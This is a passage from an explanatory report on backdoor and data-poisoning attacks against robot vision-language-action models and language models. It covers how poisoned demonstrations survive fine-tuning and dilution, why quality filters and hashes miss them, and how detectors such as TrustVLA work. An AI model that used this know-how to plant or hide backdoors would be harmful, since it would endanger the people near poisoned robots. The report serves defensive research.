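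| BadVLA | 87.1% | 62.2% |
| New attack, spread over the whole model | 92.2% | 53.3% |
| New attack, confined to parts that fine-tuning changes little | 95.0% | 3.1% |

Clean fine-tuning almost erased the simplest backdoor but hardly weakened the strongest. The backdoor in the last row requires an attacker who controls the base model before its release. A contributor of poisoned recordings cannot choose where the model stores what it learns, so the row above better represents poisoned data. In that row, the trigger still lowered the robot's performance by about 39 points.

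On a real robot arm, Zhou and colleagues report an attack success rate of 79.8% after fine-tuning. This rate measures the loss relative to a clean model's performance, and the tasks were difficult to begin with. In absolute terms, task success fell from 28.3% without the trigger to 5.3% with it.

Longer training on clean data weakens a backdoor slowly and also reduces performance on normal tasks. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored OpenVLA-OFT on clean data for 5,000 steps. The attacker's task still succeeded in 73.4% of trials, down from 86.4%, while success on normal tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. Part of the drop in the attack's success may therefore come from the model's general loss of skill.

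### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

Suppose an attacker contributes 50 demonstrations to the cup dataset. In each one, a yellow jug stands near the shelf and the robot puts the cup on the floor. None of the clean demonstrations show the jug. The team can add clean demonstrations of any kind, or 450 in which the jug is present and the robot shelves the cup correctly.

| Clean demonstrations | Clean ones with the jug | Poisoned share of the dataset | Poisoned share of demonstrations with the jug | Ī between jug and wrong action |
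|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.8% | 100% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.05% | 100% | 1 |
| 1,450 | 450 | 3.3% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 100,450 | 450 | 0.05% | 10% | 0.15 |

Growing the clean set a hundredfold makes the poisoned share look negligible, but every demonstration with the jug still trains the robot to take the wrong action. The final column gives the normalised mutual information from the shortcut analysis, which applies here because a trigger is a shortcut that someone has planted. This value stays at 1 no matter how many demonstrations without the jug the team adds, and falls steeply once the jug also appears alongside correct behaviour.

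Analysing the training loss leads to the same conclusion. A model that can fit each situation separately minimises the logarithmic loss by matching its predicted probabilities to the recorded frequencies. When the jug is in view, such a model gives the wrong action a probability of 100% if trained on either of the first two datasets and 10% if trained on either of the others. If it always takes the most likely action, the 450 demonstrations remove the backdoor. If it samples from its predictions, it may still take the wrong action one time in ten when the jug is in view.

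Real models share parameters between situations, so they do not fit each one separately. More data might therefore help indirectly, by training the policy so strongly to shelve cups that 50 exceptions have little effect.

### Evidence from language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested dilution directly on text. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of their data.

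The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the training data.

The fine-tuning experiments resemble the jug example more closely. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the attack succeeded. For every poisoned example, the dataset contained a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. Even these closely related clean examples did not remove the backdoor, presumably because none showed the trigger with a refusal.

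This finding may not apply to robots. Gibberish, a switch of language and compliance are simple behaviours compared with picking up a particular object and carrying it somewhere, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more poison. Their fine-tuning also made one pass through the data, so it used every poisoned example once regardless of the dataset's size. Robot developers often fix the number of training steps instead. A policy would then train on each poisoned jug demonstration about 95 times less often with 100,000 clean demonstrations than with 1,000, so dilution might work better.

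No published VLA study appears to have kept the number of poisoned demonstrations constant while adding clean ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested poisoning rates of 2%, 4% and 10%, but they converted existing demonstrations into poisoned ones, so both the number and the share of poisoned demonstrations rose. With OpenVLA, average success on the attacker's task was 61.1%, 75.4% and 75.7%, respectively. When Huang and colleagues tested the same attack on OpenVLA at a 1% poisoning rate, it succeeded only 10.6% of the time. This could mean that attacks on robots, like those on language models, need some minimum number of poisoned examples to work, but the two teams used different attacker's tasks and trigger objects.

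Diversity might raise that minimum. BackdoorVLA's success rate averaged 28.1% in the Long suite, compared with 81.5% in the Object suite. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the Long tasks are diverse and have few demonstrations each, so a small amount of poison cannot cover all the variations. Long tasks are also harder in general, which may account for part of the gap. Raising the poisoning rate from 4% to 10% increased the attack's success against OpenVLA on the Long tasks from 19.2% to 49.4%, and the stronger attack by Huang and colleagues averaged 68.6% in that suite at a poisoning rate of only 1%.

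### Covering a trigger nobody has identified

The 450 extra demonstrations work only because the team knows the jug is the trigger. A trigger can be almost anything. Against OpenVLA in the Object suite, BackdoorVLA succeeded at least 98.9% of the time whether the trigger was a cup, a wine bottle or a popcorn container. Other studies use a phrase in the instruction or a particular state of the robot's joints as the trigger. A team that didn't know the trigger would need 450,000 demonstrations to record 450 for each of 1,000 household objects.

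Varied clutter would be a more efficient way to cover many objects. If 100,000 clean demonstrations each had ten background objects drawn at random from those 1,000, each object would appear in about 1,000 clean demonstrations. If the jug were one of them, the poisoned share of demonstrations with the jug would fall to 50 in 1,050, or 4.8%, even if nobody had suspected the jug. Diversity could therefore protect against poisoning when volume does not.

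An attacker could get around this protection by choosing an object outside the list, or a combination of objects. Each pair of objects would appear together in only about nine of the clean demonstrations, so 50 poisoned ones showing that pair would outnumber them by more than five to one. The idea is also untested on robots.

A model may also fail to learn a rare pattern, malicious or not. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, studied attackers who can poison data but cannot control training. They attribute the weakness of earlier backdoor attacks in this setting to what they call gradient interference. Two nearly identical images, one with the trigger and one without, are paired with different actions, so they push the model's parameters in opposing directions. The clean examples are far more numerous, so their effect tends to dominate. In their data-poisoning tests on LIBERO's Spatial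 suite, BadNet achieved its target in only 4.5% of trials and an adapted version of the more advanced BadVLA in 13.1%. They report that their own method exceeded 80% with 5% of the data poisoned. The earlier attacks also reduced success on normal tasks to between 4.5% and 17.5%, which makes the comparison less clear, because models that had lost most of their ability could hardly have carried out the attacker's task.

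Huang and colleagues found that clean and poisoned examples pushed the shared parameters in conflicting directions 68% of the time under conventional training, and 38% of the time under their own training method. A defender cannot rely on this interference, since both papers describe ways around it. It can also hurt the defender, because 450 corrective demonstrations in a dataset of 100,000 are also a rare pattern that the model may not learn properly.

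### Can quality filters catch competent poison?

Checks for jerky motion or faulty sensors are meant to catch mistakes, so they would probably miss the poisoned demonstrations that Zhou and colleagues created, which they describe as physically plausible and coherent over time. A check that compares commands with the arm's actual motion could catch a cruder forgery, in which someone replaced the recorded commands but left the original video and joint readings.

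Checking whether the outcome matches the instruction is more promising. In the real-robot experiment by Huang and colleagues, the instruction stayed the same while the poisoned demonstrations showed a different task. Someone watching all 202 recordings for a task would have a good chance of noticing the two in which the arm moved a cup that the instruction didn't mention. The check would miss poisoned demonstrations in which the robot completes the requested task dangerously, for example by swinging a knife close to a person.

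Watching everything becomes impractical as the dataset grows. Suppose a reviewer always recognises poison on sight and inspects a random fraction f of the recordings. The chance of finding at least one of 50 poisoned recordings is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^50

A 95% chance of finding poison requires f to be about 5.8%, which means watching about 60 recordings when the clean set has 1,000 and about 5,800 when it has 100,000. Adding clean data without the trigger therefore leaves the harmful association intact and increases the number of recordings reviewers must watch to find the poison.

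The scoring methods that researchers developed for ordinary quality problems might behave in unexpected ways:

| Method | Likely response to competent poison |
|---|---|
| DemInf, which favours predictable actions | Uncertain. A few poisoned demonstrations may look like outliers, while a larger group with a distinctive trigger may look highly predictable. |
| Cupid, which traces failures back to demonstrations | Little use while the trigger is absent from the trial runs, but potentially valuable after an incident. |
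| Gradient comparison with trusted demonstrations, as in Lee and colleagues' filter | Could detect the conflict between clean and poisoned examples, unless the attacker has reduced it. |
| Re-Mix, which favours parts of the data with room for improvement | Might give a poisoned part more weight if its wrong actions are consistent and easy to learn. |

These are predictions based on how each method works. The backdoor studies mainly tested defences that alter the finished model or its inputs. Nobody appears to have run competently performed but poisoned demonstrations through a filter and measured both how many it removed and how strong the backdoor remained.

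Such a test would also need to count the useful recordings that the filter discards, because poisoned demonstrations and rare recoveries both show unusual actions in unusual situations.

### Provenance and official guidance

If a team has provenance records and finds one demonstration in which the cup ends up on the floor, it can trace the other 49 through their contributor. It can also search for objects that appear in only one contributor's recordings. Such objects would be rarer and easier to notice if contributors shared objects, which also reduces accidental shortcuts.

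Liu, Chen and colleagues want provenance records to cover videos, captions, simulator assets and generated scenes as well as demonstrations. They argue that checks must examine whole sequences, because the poison may be in the transitions between frames that each look normal. They also recommend keeping execution logs, human corrections, simulated runs and trusted validation data apart until someone has checked them. This matters for DAgger and similar methods, which keep adding corrections to the dataset. A malicious correction is labelled as the expert's answer to a difficult situation, so a curator would want to keep it.

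*AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published in May 2025, recommends tracking where data comes from, verifying files with cryptographic hashes and using digital signatures to authenticate approved changes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Hashes and signatures can therefore expose tampering after a demonstration enters the dataset, but not sabotage during the original recording, because a saboteur with legitimate access can sign a poisoned file like any other.

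A laboratory that downloads a base model may not have access to the original training recordings. It can verify that its file is the one the publisher released, but not what data the model was trained on.

### Detecting a backdoor in a finished model

Generic ways of disrupting a trigger have mostly failed. Li, Zhao and colleagues added noise to the images, altered the text of instructions, and used a language model to screen for suspicious ones. Without a defence, the BackdoorVLA attack had an average success rate of 75.4% on OpenVLA, and the best of these measures reduced it only to 54.7%. A protective prompt reduced it to zero, but the robot then also failed every normal task.

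Methods that examine the model's internal workings have done better. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) monitors how a VLA's internal uncertainty develops as it processes an image. It needs a small set of clean runs to learn the normal pattern. When the uncertainty departs from that pattern, it searches for a small region of the image whose removal restores the pattern, then paints over that region before the robot acts. Like the runtime patch defences, it leaves the model unchanged.

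Against BadVLA in LIBERO, the defence raised average task success with the trigger present from zero to 90.2% and barely changed task success without it. By the researchers' measure, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 7.0%. Compressing the images or adding noise had no effect on the same attack.

The method relies on the trigger occupying a small part of the image. Fu and colleagues do not guarantee recovery when the trigger affects the whole image, when it cannot be separated from an object the robot needs, or when the attacker adapts to the defence. In those cases, the system should stop safely if it detects a problem. The method also does not cover triggers in the instruction. In tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, text triggers worked better than visual ones, with average success rates of 66.7% and 46.2% respectively.

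Detection could also make data work more effective. A curator who does not know which object acts as the trigger may learn it from a flagged region. The team could then search the dataset for that object, trace the contributors, and record clean demonstrations with it, equivalent to the 450 with the jug. Fu and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Missing standard tests

In their July 2026 survey, Liu, Chen and colleagues found no reusable benchmark for the training stage. Researchers have studied persistence only with individual, incompatible setups. The survey calls for standard poisoning budgets, a common inventory of triggers, and a shared way to measure how far poisoned synthetic data contaminates models later trained on it. It says the field also lacks shared collections of backdoored models and standard tests for auditing the small add-on modules that developers use to adapt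 a model.

A standard poisoning budget would need to state both the number of poisoned demonstrations and their share of the dataset. A 1% budget means two demonstrations for a laboratory with 200, and about 10,000 for a collection the size of Open X-Embodiment. If robots behave like the language models that Souly and colleagues tested, a benchmark that fixes only the percentage would make large datasets look far harder to poison than they are.

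Liu, Chen and colleagues also want evaluations to continue after an attack ends, recording how long detection and recovery take and whether corrupted data still affects the robot. For a dataset defence, that would mean removing the suspected recordings, retraining the policy, and testing it again with the trigger in view. The retrained policy would also need a full set of ordinary trials, including recoveries and rare hazards, to show whether removing the recordings had worsened its performance.
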